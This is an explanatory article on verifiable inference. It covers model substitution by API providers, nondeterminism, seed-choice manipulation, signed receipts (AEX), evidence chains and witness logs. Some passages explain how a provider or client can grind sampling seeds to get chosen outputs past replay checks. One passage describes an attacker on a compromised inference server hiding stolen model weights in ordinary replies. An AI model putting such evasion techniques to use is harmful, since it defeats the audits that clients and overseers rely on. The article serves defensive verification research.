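# Verifiable inference: proving which model, seed and configuration produced an output

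## What has to be fixed before an output can be checked

Verifiable inference is a family of methods for attaching evidence to an AI model's output so that someone other than the company running the model can check where the output came from. "Inference" here means running a trained model. Most users of large language models send a request over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns text, and they rely on the provider's word for which model wrote it. Verifiable inference is meant to let a verifier test that claim. The verifier may be the client, an auditor, another server or the public.

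A client pays for a named model with 70 billion parameters, sends a question and receives three paragraphs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what the client cannot learn from the text: which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it used the randomness it had promised.

Models leave stylistic traces in their text. Earlier classifiers told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and a large model from a smaller one in the same series about 80% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models and their quantized copies (the same models with their numbers stored in a coarser, 8-bit format). Across four models and four classifiers, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as chance. When asked about itself, a model would name its family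 and developer, but it gave its size or number format correctly less than 5% of the time, and one hidden instruction ("You are LLaMA...") was usually enough to make even the family name wrong. A statistical test over many outputs did poorly on the smaller models, where it usually detected quantization about as often as it would have raised a false alarm. A provider that recognizes test questions can also send only those to the real model.

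Some providers, at least at the disreputable end of the market, appear to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini more cheaply or in countries the official services exclude. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies to specially built questions with the replies of known models. On a medical benchmark, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% and the resold versions about 37%. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, because the method is probabilistic.

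### The claim as a formula

Solberg writes the claim that needs evidence as

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where y is the output, x the prompt and W the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The last input, r, is the sampling seed, the number from which all the randomness in the answer derives. F is the procedure that turns the other three into text.

F works in small steps. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampling rule picks one of them as the next token. The server appends this token to the text and repeats the process until something ends the answer. To turn logits into probabilities, the server divides each by a setting called the temperature T and normalizes:

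$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 5 and 4. The first token has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%, and this limit is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, the choice is random, and the seed determines which token is chosen.

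Once W, x and r have fixed values and F has one exact definition, y has one correct value, and a verifier can check an output against it.

### The execution identity

The execution identity is everything that determines the output apart from the prompt and the seed, so it includes W and all the choices inside F. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists fourteen entries in a configuration for a commercial service, a few of which are needed only for Song's proof system. Six parts of the identity matter most.

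- The weights themselves. A provider can serve a 70-billion-parameter model under the name of its 405-billion-parameter sibling and save most of the memory and computing time. It can also do this only under heavy load, or only for some requests. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) starts from this incentive, to which its authors add the pressure to answer quickly.
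- The number formats. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the memory that the weights take up. The logits shift slightly everywhere, so most tokens stay the same and a few do not.
- The tokenizer, together with the template that wraps a conversation in markers showing who is speaking. The provider saves nothing by getting this wrong, but the damage can be large, as the Kimi K2 case further on illustrates.
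- Hidden prompts and settings, which the provider adds and the client never sees. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding product that limited the length of replies. One of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop from that change, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The amount of reasoning a model does before answering is another such setting, and an expensive one.
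- The sampling rule: the temperature, and any cutoffs such as top-k (consider only the k likeliest tokens) or top-p (consider only the likeliest tokens that together reach probability p). Some servers speed up generation by letting a small model draft tokens for the large one to approve. A provider that skips the approval saves money and serves the small model's text.
- The stopping rule. Each token costs computing time, so a lower cap on length is a saving, and a truncated answer may look just like a short one.

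These choices can produce very different results when many companies host the same open model. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition using a range of hosts. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while one that specializes in compressed models scored 36.7%. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. One of its engineers explained that an old version of the serving software ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at "medium" when the test had asked for "high". Microsoft had the right weights and fixed the fault within days.

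Two of the money-saving methods on Song's list leave the execution identity unchanged and tamper with the input instead. A provider can drop the earlier turns of a long conversation before running the model, so that F runs on a shorter x than the client sent. Or it can skip the run and return a cached answer to an earlier, similar request. The right model may well have generated that answer with the right settings, but not for this client.

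### Commitments, signatures and nonces

A provider has to commit to its model weights before producing an output. Otherwise, it could later name whichever weights suited the answer. For closed models, it has to do this without publishing the weights, which standard cryptographic tools allow.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the data produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short published value that lets others detect any later change to the data. If a provider publishes the hash of its weights today, anyone who sees the weights next year can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If outsiders might guess the data, the owner mixes in a secret random value before hashing so that outsiders cannot test their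 guesses against the published hash.

A plain hash has a drawback for a file of many gigabytes, which is that checking any part of it means reading all of it. A Merkle tree removes this. Say the weights come in four chunks, W₁ to W₄. The provider hashes each chunk to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

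Here ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The provider publishes only the root, R. To prove later that W₃ is the chunk it committed to, the provider sends W₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes W₃ to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks whether the result equals R. An altered W₃ would give a different root. With about a million chunks, the provider would send twenty hashes instead of two. Solberg's system commits to its weights with this kind of root, which anyone can recompute if the weights are public.

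A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signed message may still be false. Song objects that signed receipts come from the party whose cheating is in question.

A nonce is a value used only once. The client sends a random number as the nonce with each request and accepts only evidence that includes it. Old evidence contains a different nonce, so the provider cannot pass off that evidence, or a cached answer, as new.

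### Why two honest runs can differ

Even with all of this fixed, running the same model again to check an output often produces different text, including when the provider is honest.

The underlying problem is how computers store fractions. A floating-point value keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. Each addition can lose a little this way, and the loss depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

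Horace He argues that, for language models, the order of additions changes from one run to the next mostly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines on a graphics chip (GPU), called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A client's logits therefore depend slightly on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The usual explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, which He considers mostly wrong for language models. The computation that produces the logits does not need any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave results identical to the last bit.

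*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that changing the number or version of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long chain of thought. In models that divide their work among many sub-networks ("experts"), the choice of expert for one token can also depend on other people's text in the same batch, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*.

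These differences usually affect only the last digits of the logits and leave the top token unchanged, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied. In He's test, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where chance should play no part, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Because each token affects the ones after it, runs that have diverged match again only by chance.

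A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because rounding noise can also cause one. The verifier can allow for some noise but must then decide how much, and a provider using a slightly coarser number format may stay within that limit. The alternative is to remove the noise, either with kernels that make runs repeatable (He's version gave 1,000 identical outputs) or with an integer model, which uses whole-number arithmetic so the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

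### Two incidents from 2025

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other firms sell access to them. In 2025 Moonshot complained that quality varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the public test Moonshot released, which focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to have another program do something. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference on these measures. Moonshot sells access too and uses its own service as the reference, so it is not a neutral judge, though it cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs that also favored the official service.

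Moonshot AI's 2026 follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traced a significant share of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. The company responded by forcing the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95 on its own service when the model runs in thinking mode. It then found subtler but widespread differences between outside vendors and the official service.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that one engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, produced 218 valid tool calls out of more than 1,200 expected. vLLM was silently dropping a formatting option, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued in plain text instead of beginning a reply. Fixing this and another template fault raised the number of valid calls to around a thousand. The weights were the same before and after,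 so a check against a commitment to the weights alone would have passed both versions.

The other incident happened inside a company serving its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.

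The sampling bug was the strangest of them. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some of the steps to 32-bit. Parts of the program then disagreed about which token was the likeliest, and that token could drop out of consideration altogether. Anthropic had put in a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code, believed they had cured the cause, and took the workaround out. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate top-k routine, which for certain batch sizes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic withdrew the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. (Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai and Chinese characters to this bug. By Anthropic's own account,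 they came from the other one.)

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A client cannot confirm this from the text. For weeks, Anthropic could not tell a broken sampler from ordinary variation in complaints, so even an honest provider has reason to want outputs that somebody can check.

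### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can accompany an output. In a signature, as in the signed receipts of *AEX* (2026), the issuer of a response uses its key to vouch that the output belongs to a particular request. In a hardware attestation, the machine uses an internal key to sign a statement of what software and data it has loaded. In a replay, a verifier who has the weights reruns the declared model on the prompt and the claimed output, and judges whether it would have produced the same tokens. In a cryptographic proof, the provider supplies a proof that anyone can check without repeating the computation and, if the proof is zero-knowledge, without learning the weights.

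## The seed: who chooses it and when

The seed is the only input to F that someone invents for each request. A provider can commit to its weights months ahead, and the client already has the prompt. But a party that can choose the seed freely can often choose the output too, and that output would still pass a replay or proof check.

### From logits to a token

Say a client asks a model whether a plan is safe. The reply could begin with one of three tokens: "No" with a logit of 2.0, "Yes" with 1.5 or "Maybe" with 0.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%.

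Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, make the choice by Gumbel-max sampling. From the seed, the program generates a random-looking number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It turns each u into a noise value g, adds the noise to the logit, and picks the token with the highest score:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad \text{score}_i = \ell_i + T\,g_i$$

If the seed happens to give 0.295, 0.578 and 0.405 for the three tokens, the noise values are −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1.

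| Token | Logit | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Yes | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Maybe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Yes" wins, although "No" was likelier before the noise came in.

Over random seeds, token i wins with probability pᵢ. This is equivalent to giving each token a random waiting time of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ and choosing the token with the shortest wait. Doubling a token's probability halves its average wait, and because the waits are exponentially distributed, token i has the shortest one with probability pᵢ. Minus the logarithm of the waiting time is ln pᵢ + gᵢ, so the token with the shortest wait has the largest ln pᵢ + gᵢ. Since ln pᵢ equals ℓᵢ/T minus a constant shared by all tokens, that token also has the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

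Once the seed has fixed the noise, nothing random is left, but the output still depends on the settings. With the same noise at temperature 0.5, "No" scores 1.9 and "Yes" scores 1.8, so the answer changes to "No". This happens at any temperature below 0.625.

Inverse-probability sampling is the other common method. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Hugging Face's model library and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, both use it. The sampler lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, then draws one random number per output token and picks the token whose interval contains it. If "No" covers 0 to 0.574, "Yes" covers 0.574 to 0.922 and "Maybe" covers the rest, a draw of 0.80 selects "Yes".

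Inverse-probability sampling and Gumbel-max draw tokens from the same distribution, but rounding noise affects them differently. In inverse-probability sampling, a slight change in the probability of "No" moves every boundary after it, so the draw can land on a neighboring token unrelated to the change. In Gumbel-max, a slight change can only switch the result to a token that already had nearly the highest score. FlashProve-Next, Song's proof system, uses Gumbel-max to pick one of about 4,700 groups of 32 tokens, then inverse-probability sampling to pick a token within the group. A proof has to account for thousands of noise values per step, instead of the roughly 152,000 that plain Gumbel-max would need on the same vocabulary.

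### A provider that keeps trying

Grinding means trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives a convenient result. Suppose 1% of the outputs a model might give to some prompt have a property the provider wants, such as recommending a partner's product. The chance of finding at least one in n tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. The provider sends the lucky output together with its seed. A verifier who reruns the declared model with that seed gets the same text, because the weights, the settings and the arithmetic are all as declared.

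A provider can often grind for much less than it would cost to generate 300 full replies. The logits for the first token don't depend on the seed, so a provider that wants the reply to open with "Yes" can compute them once and then test seeds against them, which takes only some hashing. This also works for a whole sentence. The provider runs the model once over the sentence to get the logits at every position, then searches for a seed that makes each draw land on the right token. If the model would write that sentence one time in a million, about three million seeds give a 95% chance of success. With inverse-probability sampling, most of those tries fail after a hash or two, so an ordinary processor can get through them in seconds.

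An attacker can also use grinding to smuggle data out. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides the stolen weights in ordinary replies. If the attacker could pick its own seeds, it would need about 256 tries to find a reply whose hash starts with eight chosen bits, and an outside accomplice could recover those bits from the text. In their formal model, the attacker receives a random seed and cannot choose it. One of their limits on how fast weights can leak also requires that the noise for each token depend on the text so far and that the attacker look up only a capped number of random values. They suggest enforcing the cap by making the server produce tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves little time to search.

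### A client that shows only the best run

Clients can grind too. If a model approves a risky plan in one run out of twenty, a client who asks 59 times has a 95% chance of at least one approval, and can then show only that run to a regulator, a boss or a business partner.

Every run in the series is valid. The model wrote the approval with the declared weights and a properly derived seed, so a signature, an attestation, a replay and a proof would all pass. The regulator is misled only because the client did not show the 58 other runs. Evidence about a single output cannot fix this, so the evidence also has to cover those runs.

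The natural tool is a log that the client cannot edit. Rinberg and colleagues' proposed defense against weight theft assumes an append-only, tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed. An auditor with such a log would find all 59 runs, as long as the search covers near-copies of the prompt, since a client could add a comma each time to avoid an exact match.

A request number on each reply would also expose the gaps, but Song rules out any running counter that clients can see, because it would tell each client how much traffic the others send. A separate count for each client would avoid that leak.

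Neither a log nor a counter helps with runs that never reach the provider. If the weights are public and the client can compute the seed itself, the client can try requests privately until one yields "Yes" and submit only that one, so the log shows a single run.

### Sable's seed formula

Sable, the proof system by Solberg, takes the choice of seed away from the provider. It computes the sampling seed as

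$$r = \text{SHA256}(\text{seed} \,\|\, n_c \,\|\, C_W \,\|\, \text{SHA256}(x) \,\|\, \text{policy})$$

Here n_c is the client's nonce, C_W is the commitment to the weights, x is the prompt, and "policy" is the temperature, maximum length and stop tokens. SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

The word "seed" inside the brackets is almost certainly a fixed label, the literal word, and not a value that somebody supplies and could therefore grind. Solberg never says so outright, but the claim in a Sable proof has exactly five items: the weight commitment, the policy, the prompt, the output and the client's nonce. The verifier recomputes r from these, and none of them is a separate seed. Solberg also writes that the client's nonce "fixes the sampling seed". The provider does pick one random value, a salt, but it goes into the proof's randomness and doesn't affect r.

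Solberg does not go through the inputs one by one. Their effects follow from how a hash behaves:

- The label separates this use of SHA-256 from the others in Sable, such as the weight commitment, so that a value computed for one purpose cannot double as a value for another.
- The client's nonce is 256 bits long. Until it arrives, the provider cannot know the draws, so it has nothing to search through.
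- The weight commitment ties the draws to one model. A nonce that gave a convenient answer with one version of the weights is worthless with another.
- The hash of the prompt does the same for the question. A client who has found a nonce that makes the model approve one plan has to start again for the next plan.
- The policy stops anyone from adjusting the settings against known noise. In the three-token example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 turned "Yes" into "No" because the noise stayed the same. Under Sable's formula, a new temperature brings new noise.

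The draw for the token at position t then comes from hashing r together with t. Sable uses inverse-probability sampling with whole-number weights, giving the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and scaling the others in proportion. If a token is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, its weight rounds to zero and the model can never produce it.

The formula prevents anyone from reusing a lucky result with another model, prompt or setting, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts. The client picks the nonce, and Sable is meant for models with public weights, so the client can try different nonces on its own hardware until it gets an output it likes.

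The provider has one weak way left to influence the output, which is to refuse requests until it gets a nonce it likes. Forcing an answer that has a 1% chance would mean refusing about 99 requests in 100, which customers would notice, but suppressing that answer takes only one refusal in 100, which looks like an ordinary outage. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt, or send nonces only under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer. An honest provider also has to refuse on rare inputs, when a number inside Sable's integer model leaves its allowed range. If the weights are public, the client can confirm this by running the model.

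None of this matters at temperature 0, where the nonce doesn't affect the answer. A provider may send a stored proof when a prompt repeats, which Solberg considers harmless.

### FlashProve-Next's key and nonces

Song designed FlashProve-Next for models whose weights stay secret, so the client must not know the noise. In the three-token example, a client who knew the noise and saw "Yes" would learn that 0.6 plus the logit of "Yes" was more than −0.2 plus the logit of "No". The logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes" must then be less than 0.8. With enough such replies, the client could estimate the logits closely.

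FlashProve-Next therefore derives the noise from a secret 256-bit sampling key. The provider commits to the key when it publishes the model, in the same short value that fixes the weights and the hidden prompts, so it cannot switch keys between requests. The client never sees the key.

Each request also has two nonces. The client sends one of at least 128 bits to guard against recycled replies. The server draws another of 256 bits for each attempt and returns it at the start of the reply. The server's nonce protects the model. Without it, a client could reuse one nonce with slightly different prompts, get the same noise each time, and look for the point where the choice flips.

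But the server's nonce also gives the provider some control over the seed. The provider holds the key and has already seen the client's nonce when it draws its own, so it can try 300 server nonces and keep the one whose output it prefers. Song places this outside what the system protects against, along with other small tampering by a provider that has done the full computation. This is consistent with the system's purpose of catching providers who cut costs, since trying extra nonces saves them nothing. But it leaves clients unprotected against a provider that steers the model's output this way.

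Requiring the provider to send a hash of its nonce before it sees the request could close this gap. The provider would then be committed to a nonce it chose without knowing the request, and the client could not predict the noise. Anyone who wanted another try would have to make another live request, which a log can record. Either side could still abandon a result it disliked, so the log would have to include refused and abandoned requests.

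### Same seed, different text

Even an untampered seed may not reproduce an output. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, and the replies still diverged occasionally, mostly at a few positions. Rounding noise is enough to explain these differences, while a mismatch in the sampler causes far more divergence.

A seed is the starting point for a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands it into a long series of numbers. Given the seed 42, two common generators, the Mersenne Twister and Philox, produce unrelated series, so the prover and verifier have to use the same generator.

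Engines that share a seed must also be at the same place in the series of random numbers. Many generators keep an internal state that changes with every draw, so each number depends on how many came before it. For example, engines A and B might have the same weights, seed, generator and inverse-probability sampler, and both be writing a reply in a data format that always opens with a brace. Engine A skips the random draw for the brace because there is nothing to choose, while engine B draws a number and ignores it. If the generator's first two numbers are 0.80 and 0.31, A uses 0.80 for the next token and writes "Yes", while B uses 0.31 and writes "No". They stay one draw out of step from then on. If a verifier uses A to replay output from an honest provider running B, the provider will appear to have used the wrong seed.

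vLLM gives each request its own generator, which at least keeps one customer's draws from shifting another's. Sable and FlashProve-Next avoid the problem by computing each token's randomness directly from its position, so a skipped draw has no effect on later ones. The two sides then need to agree on how to count positions. In FlashProve-Next the count runs through hidden reasoning, visible text and the end marker, and it includes tokens that a stop rule later cuts from the reply.

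The sampling code has to match as well. Before comparing Hugging Face's library with vLLM, Karvonen and colleagues had to add code that made the library sample the way vLLM does. Smaller details can also change the result, such as how a sampler handles ties at the top-p cutoff. FlashProve-Next keeps all the tied tokens, while the usual method sorts the tokens and may keep only some of the tied ones. The core of a sampler is usually a few dozen lines, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies serving open models settle on one public version and let clients set the seed for each request. Their replay test, Token-DiFR, needs a shared sampler at any temperature above zero.

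Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens that are checked using the large model, requires more random draws. In the original algorithm, the server draws a random number to accept or reject each proposed token with a certain probability. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from an adjusted distribution, and if it accepts the whole batch, it samples one more token. Each text is as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling, but the same seed leads to a different text. To make such outputs checkable, Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record which of these cases produced each token and that the verifier also run the draft model. They did not test this method because the version of vLLM they used did not have speculative decoding.

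FlashProve-Next does not need the extra draws. Its sampling rule always picks the same token given the same logits and noise, so the draft model can propose the token it would pick under that noise, and the server keeps the proposal only if the large model picks the same one. Song has a machine-checked proof that this gives the same text as generating one token at a time, as long as the large model's logits are the same in both cases. Each disagreement slows generation because the server discards draft tokens. In a test on artificial logits with moderate differences between the two models, the picks matched 85% of the time with plain Gumbel-max, 74% with Song's groups of 32, and 30% with inverse-probability sampling. Song has not measured the rate on real models.

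## Signed receipts for API responses: AEX

Receipts require less of a provider than the other kinds of evidence, because the provider can sign its replies without changing how it runs the model. *AEX*, a protocol by Yongjie Guan, adds a receipt to replies from the JSON APIs that many providers already offer, in one extra field. Guan calls this field an "attestation", but a provider can produce it with any signing key and no special hardware.

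### The fields of a receipt

The client asks for a receipt by adding a field to its request. The field can include a nonce and can mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an ordinary reply.

The receipt contains a request commitment, which is a hash of what the client sent. Two JSON messages can mean the same thing but differ in spacing, in the order of their fields or in how they write a number (1 or 1.0). AEX therefore converts every message to a standard form, written JCS below, before hashing it:

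$$\text{request commitment} = \text{SHA256}(\text{label} \,\|\, \text{JCS}(\text{binding mode},\ \text{covered fields},\ \text{nonce}))$$

The client chooses a binding mode, which determines whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except some named fields, or only some named fields. Gateways often add harmless data such as tracking numbers, which would change a hash of the whole request. When the hash covers only named fields, it also records which of them are absent. If a client names "temperature" without setting it, a gateway that adds a temperature of 0 changes the hash. A client that names only the model and the temperature leaves the conversation itself unprotected.

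The output commitment is a hash of the complete reply without the receipt field. The receipt's issuer signs both commitments together with the client's nonce. The client can download the issuer's public key from a fixed address on the issuer's site, but it must decide which issuers to trust. A reseller like those Zhang and colleagues tested could publish its own key and sign every reply correctly. If the client accepts only the original developer's key, a reseller that answers from another model cannot provide a valid signature.

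### One request through a gateway

Companies often send requests through a gateway, a server between the client and the provider. Suppose a client asks "Is this plan safe?" and the gateway adds a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that reads "Answer in one sentence." If the provider signed the request it received, the client would see that it didn't match the one it sent, but could not tell whether the gateway had rewritten it or an attacker had tampered with it.

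When an AEX gateway rewrites a client's request, it signs a receipt stating that A, the commitment to the original request, became B, the commitment to the rewritten one, under a named policy. Both commitments use the same nonce and binding mode. The gateway forwards the receipt with the new request. The provider runs the model and signs a receipt for its reply, whose commitment is P. If the gateway then deletes a phone number from the reply, the commitment changes to Q, and the gateway signs for that change too. Finally, the gateway signs the receipt that the client gets.

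| Signature | What it covers | What the client can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for the new request | A, B, policy name | A |
| Provider, for its original reply | A, B, P | A |
| Gateway, for the edited reply | A, B, P, Q, policy name | A, Q |
| Gateway, for the final receipt | A, B, Q, the nonce and the other three receipts | A, Q |

The client cannot recompute B or P because it never saw the system prompt or the phone number. Instead, it checks that all the signatures are valid and that the links connect A to B for the request and P to Q for the reply.

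The client then knows who changed the messages and under what policy name, but not what the changes were. The gateway could have added "Call every plan safe" under the same policy name, and all four signatures would still verify. The signatures do commit the gateway to one prompt, so if it discloses that prompt, the client can rebuild the rewritten request and check it against B.

A gateway that doesn't change the reply can let the provider sign the final receipt. If an intermediary rewrites the request without signing for the change, the request commitment in the final receipt doesn't match A, and the client's software reports a mismatch.

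### Streamed text

Chat services usually send a reply in chunks while the model is still writing. AEX hashes each chunk together with its number to get H₁, H₂ and so on, and folds these into a running value:

$$\text{chain}_0 = \text{SHA256}(\text{label} \,\|\, A \,\|\, B), \qquad \text{chain}_i = \text{SHA256}(\text{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

The value after the last chunk is the output commitment. Anyone who alters, drops or reorders a chunk changes that value.

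Suppose a reply has two chunks, "The plan is safe" and " only if the valve stays shut", and the connection fails after the first. The client sees what looks like a full approval. The provider can guard against this by signing checkpoints, which cover the running value so far. A client with a valid checkpoint but no final receipt knows that the first words are genuine and that the reply is incomplete. This protects only against cuts made after signing, so a provider that stops the model early to save money can still sign the short reply as complete.

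Checkpoints don't work when a gateway edits the stream, because they cover only the provider's original chunks. Guan forbids using checkpoints with edited streams, so the client can't verify any of an edited reply until it ends.

### What a valid receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that a trusted issuer signed a statement linking a particular request to a particular output. Guan states that the receipt does not prove which weights produced the output, whether the provider added hidden prompts, or whether the answer is true. If a provider substitutes a smaller model and signs its replies, the receipts will still verify. Receipts for the faulty replies that Anthropic's servers sent in 2025 would also verify.

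The receipt still makes cheating harder to deny. If the request commitment covers the model's name, the provider has signed a statement that this reply answers a request for that model. If other evidence later shows that a different model ran, the client can take this signed record to a court or a regulator.

Checking a receipt took little time in Guan's prototype, with a median of 0.5 milliseconds for an ordinary reply, 0.95 when two intermediaries had changed the request, and 1.5 for an edited stream. These figures come from 20 runs of each case on one machine, with a simulator in place of a language model. They exclude network delays, including the time to fetch keys from distant servers.

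### Chaining the records

Each receipt covers one exchange and doesn't refer to any other, so a client who asks 59 times gets 59 valid receipts and can show only the one for the approval. An evidence chain links separate records the way AEX links the chunks of a stream.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a simple signed record for settings such as clinical trials. Each event, such as a model call, produces a record made of a fixed number of hashes, which cover items such as the input, the output and the model version. The producer then signs the record. Because every record has the same size, an outsider cannot guess from its length whether it concerns a short question or a long medical note. Generating one took 28 microseconds on a single processor core.

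Kao defines three security properties, each as a game that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning:

- Binding: the attacker wins by finding two different events for which the same record and signature pass verification.
- Tamper detection: the attacker can request valid records for any events it likes, and wins by producing a valid record for an event it did not request.
- Non-equivocation: the attacker wins by finding two different sequences of records that end in the same final hash.

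Kao proves that winning any of these games would require forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof for non-equivocation misses one case. An attacker who found a record that turned the chain's all-zero starting value back into zeros could add it to the start of any history without changing the final hash. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256, and numbering the records would prevent it.

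Take a provider that keeps a chain of its answers about three building plans: "No" for plan 1, "Yes" for plan 2 and "No" for plan 3. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ as the records, the links are

$$\ell_1 = H(0 \,\|\, e_1), \qquad \ell_2 = H(\ell_1 \,\|\, e_2), \qquad \ell_3 = H(\ell_2 \,\|\, e_3)$$

Each record also contains the previous link, so e₃ contains ℓ₂. Plan 2 then fails, and someone wants the second record to read "No".

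If an outsider edits e₂, its signature no longer verifies, and the edited record's hash no longer matches the ℓ₂ stored in e₃.

The provider has the signing key, so it can edit e₂, sign it again, put the new ℓ₂ into e₃ and sign that again. Every check on the chain then passes. The only trace is that the chain ends in a new value instead of the old ℓ₃, which an auditor can notice only if they kept the old value. Deleting e₃ is even easier, because the first two records verify without it.

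Kao's non-equivocation property therefore guarantees only that the true history and the edited one cannot share a final hash. The provider can still keep both and show each to a different person. To catch this, someone outside the provider has to hold the latest hash.

### Witnesses

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) gives that job to a witness. AIREP is an experimental protocol for recording decisions by AI systems, such as releasing an output or blocking an action, with three classes of record. Records in the lowest class have consistent hashes, which anyone can produce by inventing a whole chain. The middle class adds a signature from a key that the verifier accepts. In the highest class, an independent witness signs the chain's identity and length, the number and hash of its latest record, and the time.

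The witness's signature protects the chain only up to the record it covers. If the witness signs at noon, when the chain has 100 records, the provider can add 40 more and delete them at 12:30 without contradicting the witness. Signing more often shortens the period in which the provider can do this. The verifier must also require a recent signature, or the provider can present an old one.

A dishonest witness can defeat the scheme by signing the true history of the three plans for one auditor and the edited history for another. Both auditors will see a valid chain with a valid witness signature. Abak acknowledges that AIREP alone cannot detect this, and that auditors would have to compare what they received, use several witnesses or rely on a public log.

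### What a public log adds

A public append-only log lets anyone keep a copy of the latest hash. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The log operator puts the records in a Merkle tree and publishes a signed root as the tree grows. For AI receipts, a client could refuse any reply whose receipt is not in such a log.

*Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's finding that, in a log of 80 million events, the proof that a record is included takes only about 3 kilobytes.

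The operator can also prove that it has not rewritten the past. Say a client saved the root R₄ when the log had four records. When the log reaches eight, its root is

$$R_8 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

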